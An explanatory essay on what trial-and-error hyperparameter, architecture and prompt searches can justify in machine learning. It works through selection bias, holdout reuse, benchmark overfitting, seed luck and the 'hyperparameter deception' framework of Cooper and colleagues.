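# What Kind of Knowledge Trial-and-Error Search Produces in Machine Learning

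## What a search is, and the claims drawn from it

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules by hand. The resulting program is called a model, and the numbers that this fitting, or training, adjusts are its parameters. Hyperparameters are settings that a person or a program chooses before training and that the model does not learn from the data, such as the model's size, how big a step each adjustment takes (the learning rate) and when to stop. Theory seldom fixes the right values for a new problem, so practitioners try many candidates, score each one and keep the best. This procedure is a search, and much of what the field knows about building its systems came from searches.

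A search ends with a list of candidates and their scores. People use the list to conclude that a method works, that it beats another method, or that a product is ready to ship. Whether the list supports those conclusions depends on how the search was run, and a headline score doesn't show that.

### Two loops

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, describe machine learning informally as a double loop. The inner loop is training: an algorithm goes through the training examples, usually many times over, and nudges the parameters so that the model's error shrinks. The outer loop picks hyperparameters, starts a training run, scores the model that comes out, and picks again. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, put the same structure into a formula. Let λ stand for one choice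 of hyperparameters, D for the training examples, A for the training algorithm and V for a second set of examples. Training produces the model A(D, λ), and M measures its error on V. The outer loop looks for the λ that minimises

f(λ) = M(A(D, λ), V).

Usually nobody can write f as an explicit function of λ. Finding f at a single value of λ requires training a model with that value, which can take hours or days.

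Training cannot usefully choose every hyperparameter along with the model's parameters, because many hyperparameters exist to constrain the model. Regularisation strength, for example, sets a penalty on large parameter values, which discourages the model from memorising its training examples. As Franceschi and colleagues point out, an algorithm that minimised the training objective over the penalty and the parameters together would always pick the smallest penalty available, whatever the data, because any penalty makes the training objective worse. The penalty's benefit can be measured only on examples that the model did not train on.

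The examples used to choose among candidates are the validation set. The winner may have won partly because it happened to suit these particular examples, in which case its validation score overstates how well it will do on new ones. An unbiased estimate needs a third set of examples, the test set, which plays no part in the choice. Franceschi and colleagues make this point in a footnote. Lindauer and Hutter (2019) likewise say in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* that picking a winner on validation data is a perfectly reasonable part of a method, but picking it on the test set gives an optimistic estimate.

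### Ways of searching

Grid search takes a short list of values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. Each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of combinations, so five hyperparameters with four values each make 1,024. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) applies nested cross-validation to this example, repeating the choice of values within each of ten splits of the data and scoring every combination five times per split. This takes 51,200 training runs, not counting the final refits.

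Random search draws combinations from chosen ranges until the budget runs out. With 100 draws, the same scheme needs 5,010 runs, including refits. Trying fewer combinations hurts the result less than one might expect, because often only a few hyperparameters matter much. If a fraction p of the search range is good, the chance that at least one of K draws lands in it is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose three hyperparameters matter and each is good over half its range, so that p is 1/8. Franceschi and colleagues calculate that 23 draws then give a 95% chance of success, however many irrelevant hyperparameters are included. A full grid with just two values for each of ten hyperparameters has 1,024 points.

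Model-guided search, of which Bayesian optimisation is the main variety, uses the results so far to choose the next point to try. It fits a statistical model of f that is quick to evaluate, then tries a point where the model predicts a good score or where its prediction is very uncertain. DeepMind used this method to tune AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and raised its win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%. Franceschi and colleagues remark that DeepMind only needed to see whether AlphaGo won, and did not need to know the mathematical expression linking its settings to its chance of winning.

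People also search by hand, following hunches. The steps of such a search are hard to retrace, and a person who keeps looking at validation results can exploit quirks in them without noticing.

### Architectures and prompts

A neural network's architecture is the number of layers, the operation each performs and the connections between them. Architecture search chooses these. The options are discrete and depend on one another (the width of a sixth layer is only a choice if the network has at least six), so the engineering is harder, but the search has the same form as the procedure above. Lindauer and Hutter define random search for architectures as drawing them at random, evaluating each and keeping track of the best so far.

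Prompt search applies the same process to prompts, the written instructions that a user or developer gives a language model. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the quality of the answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares prompt search to architecture search and divides it into a space of possible prompts, a way of estimating how well each performs, and a strategy for moving through the space. The result is the best prompt found by the time the search stops. The difference from architecture search is that the model's parameters stay fixed, so the inner loop involves no training, and each trial consists of running the model on some questions and marking its answers.

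In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) propose a method in which a language model rewrites prompts based on the errors they led to. Once the pool holds 100 prompts, the procedure scores 20 of them on the full validation set and returns the highest scorer. Test questions are used only after that. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) also tests only after choosing a prompt, but its search uses far less data. It uses 100, 200 or 300 examples, half to find failures and half to choose the winner, so the smallest searches choose on the basis of 50 examples.

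Software can now run both loops unattended. *NeoResearch* (2026) presents an autonomous system that designs models for time series, which are sequences of measurements over time. Its outer loop revises the design. Its inner loop trains the model and also tunes settings such as the learning rate, so the work is divided differently between the loops. As usual, the system selects the eligible candidate with the lowest validation error. It also keeps a valuable record of its failed attempts. Cooper and colleagues call such a record a log and want it to include everything another person would need to repeat the search: the code, the random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in a run), the search range and every observed result.

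### Six claims from one log

Suppose a team is building a model that sorts customers' messages into urgent and not urgent. It tries 100 settings, trains a model with each on the same training data, and scores every model on the same 1,000 validation messages. The best one gets 830 right, and the team reports 83%. From that log people might draw any of these claims:

1. This candidate scored 83% on these 1,000 messages.
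2. It will score 83% on fresh messages of the same kind.
3. Its method is better than a rival method.
4. The result will transfer to other models, tasks, scales or uses.
5. The team knows why it works.
6. The deployed system is reliable, or safe.

A complete log is enough to support the first claim. The log needs to include the random seed, because training involves chance and a second run without the same seed may well give a different number. Lindauer and Hutter sometimes needed several runs of the same code to reproduce a published result, and they suspected that the original researchers had been lucky.

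The team can check the prediction about fresh messages with a test set from the same source, if it has left that set alone until the end. It can't use the validation scores for this, because it used them to choose among the candidates. The likely drop from 83% depends on how many candidates the team compared, how similar they were, and how many messages it scored them on.

Even with a test score for the winner, the comparison depends on how the rival was tuned. Say the rival gets 81%, but the team ran it only once, with its default settings. The two-point lead may then reflect only the difference in tuning. Franceschi and colleagues retell a case that shows how much tuning can do. In 2015, Yogatama and colleagues searched over seven hyperparameters of logistic regression, a simple and old statistical method, on product reviews. It reached 91.56% accuracy, against 91.58% and 92.22% for two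 neural networks of the type that then led the field. The choice of search range can also change the result, even when both methods get equal effort. Cooper and colleagues reran a well-known comparison of training algorithms in which the popular algorithm Adam had come out behind. When they also searched over one further Adam setting, the gap closed. So to claim that one method is better, a team needs to run a search for each method and justify both ranges.

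Even if the comparison was fair, it covered only one company's messages and models of one size, so its result may not hold in other settings. For instance, the best learning rate for a small network is generally no longer the best when the network gets wider or deeper, unless its designers also change how the network scales. Evidence that a result transfers has to come from the new setting or from a theory that connects it to the old one.

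A result can recur in new settings without anyone being able to explain it. To find out why a method works, researchers have to intervene, for example by ablation (removing one part to see what it contributed), and they need an account that lets them predict the effect of the next intervention. Lindauer and Hutter complain that some architecture-search papers change several components at once and never establish which change produced the gain. The well-known charge that machine learning is "alchemy" is a criticism of this gap between having a method that works and being able to explain why it works.

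Reliability in use is a separate claim. The 83% figure gives a missed message about a gas leak the same weight as one about a refund. To call the deployed system reliable, the team has to know which messages will arrive and in what proportions, how much harm each kind of error does, and what the staff and the surrounding software do when the model gets one wrong. To call it safe, they need an argument connecting this evidence to a stated use. Understanding the model can't replace that argument, because a team might understand its model thoroughly and conclude for that reason that nobody should deploy it.

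A later claim among the six can hold without the earlier ones. Selection may inflate both methods' scores by the same amount, making the forecast of 83% wrong but leaving the ranking correct. A system may also work reliably for years without anyone knowing why. But each claim requires a kind of evidence that the previous one did not, and the log of a single search fully provides only the first kind.

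### Luck, reliability and skill

Which of the six claims does the team know? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* lays out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows something if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The third condition rules out lucky guesses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* includes passages in which Bertrand Russell, Keith Lehrer and Marshall Swain all deny that a belief that is true by mere luck is knowledge. If the team had picked one setting at random, announced that it was the best in the range and turned out to be right, hardly anyone would say that they knew it was the best.

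Justification does not completely rule out luck. Edmund Gettier showed this in 1963 with two short counterexamples, and philosophers have produced more since. The philosopher John Turri describes a recipe for them, taken from Linda Zagzebski, that starts with a justified belief, adds bad luck that would normally make it false, and then adds good luck that makes it true after all.

A search can produce a Gettier case. Suppose the team now gives the rival 100 settings of its own and the same 1,000 messages, and the rival still reaches only 81%. By the field's ordinary standards, the team has good reason to think its own method is better. By bad luck, though, its range left out every setting at which the method does well, and the winning setting reached 83% only because of a fortunate seed; with most other seeds, the rival would have led. By good luck, the method really is better, at settings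 nobody searched. The team's belief is true and the team has a reason for it, but that reason is unconnected to what makes the belief true. Cooper and colleagues, citing Gettier, warn of such results, which are right about performance "for the wrong reasons", such as lucky hyperparameters, and refuse to count them as reliable knowledge. Philosophers have not agreed on how to repair the traditional analysis of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports that most epistemologists accept that the cases show something about knowledge but disagree about what.

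Reliabilism judges a belief by the process that produced it rather than by the reasons the believer can offer. A belief is justified if that process usually yields truths. This suits the present subject because a search is a process that people can repeat and check. Reading the top score in a search log can justify one belief and fail to justify another. "This candidate scored 83% here" will nearly always be true when someone forms the belief that way. "It will score 83% on fresh messages" will more often be too high, since the best of 100 noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. The reliability of a search therefore has to be judged for a specific conclusion.

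Reliabilism also requires a description of the process, and it has a known weakness here, which philosophers call the generality problem. We could say that the team "picked the best of several" or that it "picked the best of 100, on 1,000 messages, from ranges it had adjusted after an earlier look at the results". Both descriptions are accurate, but the processes they describe may have very different records of success, and reliabilism has no rule for choosing between them. In practice the more detailed description is more useful, but only a reader with the log can give it, because the 83% alone doesn't show what process produced it. Cooper and colleagues set a strict standard: if a procedure could, within a reasonable budget, have led to a conclusion and could equally have led to its negation, then a person who reaches the conclusion cannot claim to know it, even if it is true.

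All this concerns knowing that something is true. Knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle or get a network to train, is at least on its face different, and searches produce a good deal of this know-how. After a few hundred runs, an engineer may be good at choosing the next range of learning rates to try but unable to defend any general statement about them. Franceschi and colleagues grant that experienced practitioners can use intuition to narrow a search when novices can't. The test of this knowledge is whether someone can succeed at the task repeatedly. A colleague who copies the engineer's best settings can rebuild the same model without gaining any of the skill, and the difference between them will show on the next dataset.

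## How much of the best score is luck

The team's best setting got 830 of the 1,000 validation messages right, and the team wants to know whether it will also get 83% of fresh messages right. Suppose the search achieved nothing, because all 100 settings have the same true accuracy of 80%. Each would get 80% right on an endless supply of such messages, but on any particular 1,000 its score will land somewhat above or below that. The typical size of this variation is the standard error:

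√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points.

A single setting would have about one chance in a hundred of reaching 83%. But the team reports the highest of 100 scores, and the highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If all the settings were equally good, the best score would therefore be expected to be about 83.2%, close to the team's 83%.

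The 3.2 points are selection bias, the amount by which the winner's score overstates its true performance because the team picked it for scoring high. The bias comes from choosing the highest of the 100 scores and then using that same score as an estimate, even though each score is unbiased on its own. A score of 83% means something different as the best of 50 trials than as the best of 500, so the number of trials should be reported with the score.

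### Correlated errors

The calculation assumed that the 100 errors were independent, and they won't be. All the models answer the same messages, and models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same hard ones. If the validation set happens to contain many easy messages, all 100 scores rise together. That shared luck makes the winner's score less certain, but it doesn't help one setting beat another, so picking the winner adds no bias from it. Only the luck that differs between settings counts. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected bias becomes

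√(1 − ρ) × 2.5 × 1.26 points.

A correlation of 0.75 halves the selection bias to 1.6 points, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 1 point. A hundred copies of one model would have no selection bias.

High correlations are common in practice. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, examined the 50 best entries in a photo-rating contest run by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. When they repeatedly split the test photos at random, the entries' scores mostly rose or fell together. They concluded that the leading teams had used related models that failed on roughly the same photos.

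### A guarantee for a fixed list

The expected bias depends on assumptions about accuracy and correlation. A cruder calculation does without them. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one candidate's score on n independent examples misses its true accuracy by more than ε. That chance is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k candidates, the chance that at least one misses by more than ε is at most k times as large. If we set this total equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve for ε, we get

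ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every score, including the winner's, is within ε of its true value. For 1,000 messages and δ = 0.05, ε is 6.4 points with 100 candidates and 9.4 points with a million. The number of candidates affects ε only through its logarithm, so multiplying it by 10,000 adds only about three points. The number of messages matters far more, since quadrupling it halves ε.

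| Candidates | Expected bias, 1,000 messages | Guarantee, 1,000 messages | Expected bias, 10,000 messages | Guarantee, 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The table's values are in percentage points. The expected biases assume that every candidate has a true score of 80% and that the candidates' errors are independent. The guarantees use δ = 0.05 and are looser because they must cover both overestimates and underestimates for every candidate, however the errors are correlated.

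### When earlier scores guide later trials

The formula requires a list of candidates that could have been written down before seeing any validation score. Grid search and random search meet this condition. Model-guided search does not, and neither does manual search by an engineer who looks at the results so far and tries something nearby. In those searches, the tenth candidate depends on the first nine scores, which depend on the validation messages, so the candidate is not independent of the messages used to score it.

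The formula becomes valid again if it counts every candidate that the search might have tried under any possible sequence of scores. Even if each score could lead to only two different next steps, a search of 100 trials would have about 2^100 possible candidates, which raises ε from 6.4 points to 19.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows the danger is real. To use it on the team's validation set, an attacker who knows nothing about the messages would submit 500 lists of random answers, urgent or not urgent. Each list has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best of them will score about 55%. The attacker then keeps the lists that scored above 50%, roughly half, and takes their majority answer for each message. Each of these lists matches the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The combined list scores about 65% on the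 same 1,000 messages, but its accuracy on new messages is still 50%. That is an error of 15 points, while the formula allows 7 for 501 candidates fixed in advance.

Honest analysts can do much the same by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 measurements on each. The labels were random, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the measurements whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign. She then combined the 500 strongest into a simple vote, which scored over 63% on the held-out examples. She had not trained on those examples in the ordinary sense, but she had used them to decide which measurements to keep.

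Their remedy is a procedure called Thresholdout, which limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data. The analyst submits a model, and the procedure compares its training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst overfits only a limited number of times. In the simulation with random labels, the false 63% disappeared. In a second simulation, with 20 measurements that did carry some information, the analyst still found a good model. The drawback is a loss of precision, since the threshold in these runs was 0.04 and a reported accuracy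 could be off by that much.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, a competition leaderboard called the Ladder, shows a new score only if an entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so a competitor can't add up tiny advantages that are never displayed. Because accuracy lies between 0 and 1, only a limited number of improvements of a given size are possible, which keeps the number of possible score sequences small. The worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, whereas under Kaggle's ordinary scoring it can grow with the square root of that number.

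The Ladder also suggests why ordinary practice may be safer than the theory implies. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is, in effect, following the Ladder's rule.

### What years of reuse did to public benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been scoring models on the same few public test sets for years, often tuning on them directly, so there was good reason to expect inflated scores. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They drew new images from the original sources, copied the original labelling procedure as closely as they could, and ran about a decade's worth of published models on the new test sets.

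Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the model that had been first came third and the one that had been fourth came first, but less than a point separated them on either set. Each point gained on the old set went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new set for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If researchers had mainly been fitting the quirks of the old test images, gains should have been smaller on the new set, especially for the latest models.

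Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. They assembled three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how consistently human labellers had agreed that an image matched its label. Average accuracy was 12 points below the original on one version and 2 points above it on another. Small choices in collecting the data changed the scores more than years of tuning seem to have done. For the messages team, this means that a forecast can fail even without selection bias, because fresh messages "of the same kind" may still differ slightly from the old ones.

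The experiment did not rule out the possibility that reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the order and the gains intact. Checking this requires fresh examples from exactly the same source as the old ones, and Kaggle has them. Its contests score entries on a public leaderboard while they run, then rank the finalists on a private portion of the same data. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a follow-up study of about a hundred of these contests, by Roelofs and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The study also found that public scores were a very good guide to private rankings, a result that *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls surprising.

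This is good evidence about large test sets and contestants who are trying to win on the private data, but it doesn't show that close rankings mean much. In the photo contest, Blum and Hardt tested whether the public leader was really better than each of the next nine entries. After correcting for nine comparisons, they could distinguish only two of the nine from the leader on 8,400 private photos.

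It also doesn't cover a leaderboard that lets a developer score many variants in private and publish only the best. This creates selection bias even without adaptive search. Suppose one developer privately tests 20 variants on 1,000 questions and a rival enters a single model. If every model has a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the first developer can expect a lead of about 2.4 points. Readers who see only the published entries can't correct for this. Kaggle's private ranking would remove most of the advantage, because it uses data that played no part in choosing the winning variant.

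### Small validation sets

Most searches use much less data than ImageNet. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed several large collections of hyperparameter search records that included both validation and test scores. They distinguish two problems that are often both called overfitting. One is the gap between the winner's validation score and its test score. The other, which they call overtuning, occurs when the search replaces a setting with one that has a better validation score but is actually worse. Even a large gap does not make the choice worse if every candidate's validation score is inflated equally.

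The analysis excludes the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test score. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. In about 10% it was severe, and the search ended with a setting that did worse on test data than the default or the first one tried. One of the collections showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the runs.

For one collection, Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. For a simple linear method on 500 examples, scored by accuracy on a single held-out fifth, the fitted gap between validation and test is about 3 points. With 5,000 examples it is about half a point. Repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many different splits of the data, shrinks the gap slightly more than the extra data does. It is worth comparing the 3 points with the earlier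 arithmetic. A fifth of 500 is 100 examples, and the best of 500 equal settings with independent errors would then overshoot by about 12 points at 80% accuracy. The real gap is much smaller, presumably because the settings' errors were correlated and some settings were truly better than others. (Retraining the winner on all the data before the test also helps a little.)

Prompt searches often use even less data. If ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 50 questions, the standard error of each score is 5.7 points, and the best score will be, on average, more than 8 points too high.

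Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, used one language model to rewrite prompts for two others on five benchmarks. Across the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 points, about two-thirds as much, on test questions that the search had not used. Of the 12 runs that improved on validation, three did worse on the test. On a legal task, one prompt gained 12 points on validation and lost 2 on the test.

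The missing third doesn't measure selection bias alone. The validation sets had between 14 and 32 questions and the test sets at most 66, so both averages are rough. The rewriting model was also shown validation questions and its mistakes on them, so it could fit the prompt to those questions directly. And eight of the 17 runs returned the last prompt, not the one with the best validation score, so those runs involved no choice of a maximum. When Mitra and Mahmud also showed the rewriting model test questions, test accuracy was 95.3%, against 73.4% when they withheld them. The difference gives an idea of how much a prompt search can inflate a score when it has access to the test questions.

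Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used a much larger test set in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They tuned the prompts of a research assistant that writes reports with citations, and scored its reports from 0 to 1. The winning prompt gained 0.202 on 24 validation tasks but only 0.079 on 500 test tasks about other topics. Memorisation doesn't explain the gap. Nearly half of the prompt was memorised answers to training questions, but even on those questions it gained only 0.090. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to picking a winner on few tasks with a noisy judge, and its size is roughly consistent with this. Based on their test results, the standard error of such a gain on 24 tasks is about 0.065, so the best of six equally good edits should overshoot by about 0.08. The actual overshoot was 0.123.

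### A guarantee for prompts

The formula for a fixed list looks useless for prompts, because the number of possible prompts is astronomical and the search is adaptive. There is a way round both problems. Instead of giving every candidate an equal share of the tolerated failure probability, we can assign larger shares to some, provided that we fix the shares before looking at the scoring data. If a prompt has share P, then ln k in the formula becomes ln(1/P):

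ε = √((ln(1/P) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

This holds for all prompts at once, so it doesn't matter how the search chose its prompt. The shares can come from a language model, which assigns a probability to any piece of text. They are large for short, natural prompts and tiny for long, peculiar ones.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied a related formula to recognising hate speech, with 150 to 300 examples. Their search minimised the guaranteed error rather than only the observed error. When they told the language model beforehand what the prompts were for, the search settled on "Is this hate speech?" The model gave this prompt a probability of about one in 36 million, so its guarantee is roughly the same as for a winner from a list of 36 million. Its true error was below 46.8% with 90% confidence, and its measured test error was 11.2%.

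Statisticians call such a guarantee non-vacuous, meaning it rules something out. For a long prompt that the search had tuned for accuracy alone, the guarantee was that error would be at most 163%, which rules out nothing. Madras and colleagues say that 46.8% is probably too loose to be useful, and they tried only one task. But the result does offer a reason why prompt searches on small samples don't fail more often. People and language models mostly come up with prompts that are plausible sentences, and there are far fewer of those than possible strings of text.

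### Lucky seeds

Besides the choice of messages, training adds another source of luck, because the same setting can produce a better or worse model with a different random seed. Biderman and Scheirer complain in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) that papers rarely report results over several seeds. A researcher may have drawn a good seed by chance, or dishonestly tried seeds until the test score looked right.

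A fresh test set removes the luck that comes from the choice of test examples, but not the luck that comes from the seed. Suppose again that all 100 settings average 80%, but that the seed moves a trained model's true accuracy up or down by about 1 point. If the errors are independent, the winner will now score about 84% on the test set used to pick it. On fresh messages the same trained model will score about 81.6%, because it is somewhat better than average. If the team then retrains with the winning setting and a new seed, it should expect 80%. A company that ships the original trained model keeps the extra 1.6 points, but a paper that recommends the setting needs to report an average over several seeds, with its standard error, because others who train with that setting can't expect the same gain.

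The result of a search can also depend on its random seed. Lumer and colleagues repeated their whole prompt search with three seeds. The gains on test tasks were 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112, so the improvement was not a fluke, but the shortfall from validation to test ranged from 0.034 to 0.160. The shortfall in one run would therefore have been a poor guide to how much to discount the validation result of another.

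### When luck decides the result

Real candidates are seldom equally good, and the worst case can be relaxed accordingly. Let τ be the spread (standard deviation) of the candidates' true accuracies and σ the spread of the luck that differs between them. If both are roughly normal, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the true differences are three times as large as the luck, 90% of the lead is real. If the two are equal, half of the lead will vanish on fresh data. The 83% alone fits either case, but the spread of scores in the search log gives a rough idea of which one applies. If the messages team's 100 scores have a standard deviation of about 4 points, luck of 1.26 points can account for only a tenth of the variance, and the search has probably found a real improvement. If their standard deviation is about 1.3 points,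 luck alone could have produced all the differences between them.

Selection bias is therefore small when the validation set is large, the candidates make similar mistakes, and some are much better than others. The big image benchmarks met at least the first two conditions. The bias decides the result when a search ranks many nearly equal candidates on a few dozen examples, or when someone compares the best of many trials with a single run of a rival. In the earlier example, where the rival scored 81% on one run with default settings, the two-point lead is smaller than the 3.2 points that luck could produce over 100 trials. Giving the rival 100 trials too would roughly even out the bias, but the comparison would still depend on which settings each search was allowed to try.

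The team needs its test set to forecast the winner's accuracy on new messages. If the winner's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 1,000 test messages will fall between about 77.5% and 82.5% in 95% of cases. The team can use the test set this way only once. If it dislikes the result, adjusts the settings and tests again, the test set becomes a second validation set.

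## When the range searched decides which method wins

In 2017 Ashia Wilson and four colleagues compared several optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's parameters during training. Each optimizer uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Heavy Ball adds momentum, so each step partly continues the previous ones. Adam also uses momentum, but divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradient, which makes it an "adaptive" method. In one experiment they trained VGG16, an image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 images. They tried a grid of learning rates for each optimizer, left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults, and found that SGD and Heavy Ball beat Adam.

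Cooper and colleagues reran the well-known comparison from the first section, and the gap closed when they also tuned Adam's epsilon. The gap on the first grid was statistically significant over five runs of each setting, but the error bars measured only the variation between random seeds. They use the term hyperparameter deception for cases where one search range supports a conclusion and another equally reasonable range supports its negation.

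The details of this case matter. Adam's step is the learning rate times

m / (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of the gradient and √v is its recent typical size. Epsilon is normally about 10⁻⁸ and is there to prevent division by zero. Cooper and colleagues raised it to between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². At that size it swamps √v, so every parameter's step is divided by practically the same number and the adaptation disappears. With the learning rate raised to match, what remains is Heavy Ball. They knew this beforehand, and so were confident that Adam would at least catch up with Heavy Ball.

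Whether the second search was still a search over Adam depends on what "Adam" means. If it means an adaptive method, we learn little about it from a good score with the adaptation switched off. Cooper and colleagues partly concede this, remarking that a narrower claim, about Adam with a small epsilon, might have avoided the problem.

Their other example is harder to dismiss. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network for text, with two closely related methods, Heavy Ball and Nesterov momentum. Nesterov won on a grid of nine learning rates (1, 5, 10 and so on up to 40), but Heavy Ball won on a grid of four (10, 20, 30 and 40). The larger grid includes all four of those values, so anyone who has both results should trust the one from the larger grid. A researcher who had run only the smaller grid would have had no sign of a problem.

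Such reversals were already known. Cooper and colleagues cite studies in which changing the search could overturn the published conclusion, including 2018 studies by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom on language models and by Lucic and colleagues on image generators. They also cite Henderson and colleagues, who had raised the related problem of reproducibility in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards.

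### A demon with a time budget

A significance test requires a probability for each possible outcome. We can assign probabilities to random seeds but not to search ranges, because nobody draws a range at random from a known distribution. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask what a search could have shown, and they define "could" using Descartes's evil demon, an imaginary being that devotes all its effort to deceiving us.

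The demon wants a researcher to believe a claim p, such as "SGD beats Adam". It can run any permitted search, with any permitted range and any seed, and delete the logs it dislikes before showing her the rest. It can't rig the random-number generator. Most researchers are honest, but the demon could produce on purpose anything they might stumble on by accident, so a defence against the demon protects them too.

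The framework needs two symbols. B p means that the researcher concludes p from the logs in front of her. ◇ₜ p means that the demon has a strategy that is certain to make p true and that takes, on average, no more than time t. Certainty is a weaker demand than it sounds, because the demon can delete its failures. If one search in 50 gives the result it wants, it needs 50 searches on average. A way of drawing conclusions is safe if, for every p,

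¬(◇ₜ B p ∧ ◇ₜ B ¬p).

If the demon can make her believe p within the budget, it must not also be able to make her believe not-p within the budget. The two VGG16 searches break this condition.

Cooper and colleagues then prove that a safe researcher is always possible. Start with an ordinary researcher who reasons consistently, so that she never concludes both p and not-p from the same logs, though she may conclude nothing. Now define a sceptic, who believes p only if the ordinary researcher would believe it and the demon could not have led the ordinary researcher to not-p:

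B\* p = B p ∧ ¬◇ₜ B ¬p.

Suppose the demon could lead the sceptic to p and could also lead her to not-p. If it can lead her to p, then at that point it can't bring the ordinary researcher to not-p within time t. It couldn't have done so from the start either, because it can always delete its logs and begin again. But if it can lead the sceptic to not-p, it can lead the ordinary researcher there too, since the sceptic believes only what the ordinary researcher would. This is a contradiction, so the demon can't do both.

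The proof uses no facts about machine learning, and it provides no practical test. To apply the definition, the sceptic would have to know everything the demon could produce in time t. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that working this out may be impractical.

### Making groups of trials agree

Their practical version is a defended random search. The researcher draws settings at random, divides the trials into R groups of K, and believes p only if every group separately supports it. The demon can choose the distribution that the settings come from, but only within limits: no outcome of a single draw may be more than e^g times as likely under one permitted distribution as under another. The researcher is then safe if

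R ≥ √(t · e^(gK) / K).

Let t be 1,000 trials and K be 10. If g is 0.1, the formula gives about 17 groups, so 170 trials defend against a demon with 1,000. The reason is that similar distributions can't favour opposite conclusions very strongly. Take the demon's best chance of getting one group to support p and its best chance of getting one to support not-p. The two add up to at most 2/(1 + e^(−gK)), here 1.46, so one of them is no more than 0.73. The chance that 17 groups in a row support that conclusion is below 0.5%. Each attempt costs 170 trials, so the demon would need about 35,000 on average. (One step of the published proof has an inequality the wrong way round, taking 1/(1 + x) to be at most e^(−x). Replacing e^(−x) with e^(−x/2) repairs it, and the theorem stands.)

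If g is 1, the formula requires about 1,484 groups, or 14,840 trials, which is nearly fifteen times the demon's budget. The guarantee is then empty, because the researcher ignores any shorter log and the demon can't produce one that long. With these values of t and K, the defence requires fewer trials than the demon's budget only when g is below about 0.46.

Even a g of 1 is a strict limit. If two ranges have different endpoints, one of them gives zero probability to settings that the other can draw, and no value of g is large enough. The theorem protects against searches that give different probabilities to settings within an agreed range, so it does not cover the original deception with VGG16, which came from changing the range. One search fixed epsilon near zero and the other drew it from 10¹⁰ to 10¹².

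Cooper and colleagues reran the VGG16 comparison with a looser procedure. They explored epsilon from 10⁻¹² to 10¹², narrowing towards the values that worked best, and settled on the range from 10¹⁰ to 10¹². They then ran each optimizer 200 times with random settings. In each of 10,000 rounds, they sampled 11 of the comparisons and took the majority verdict. "SGD is not better than Adam" won 78.8% of these votes, so a researcher would accept it if they required 75% agreement but would conclude nothing if they required 80%. The figure for Heavy Ball was 83.2%, which meets a threshold of 80% but not 90%.

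The choice of ranges still affects this result. Each of the 200 logs records a single run, so the votes compare ordinary runs rather than the best runs found by searches. All of Adam's runs scored between 91% and 92.2% because the preliminary search had already excluded the poor values of epsilon. Dozens of Heavy Ball's runs scored 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Most of these had a high learning rate or high momentum, so a narrower range would have excluded many of them and probably shifted the vote.

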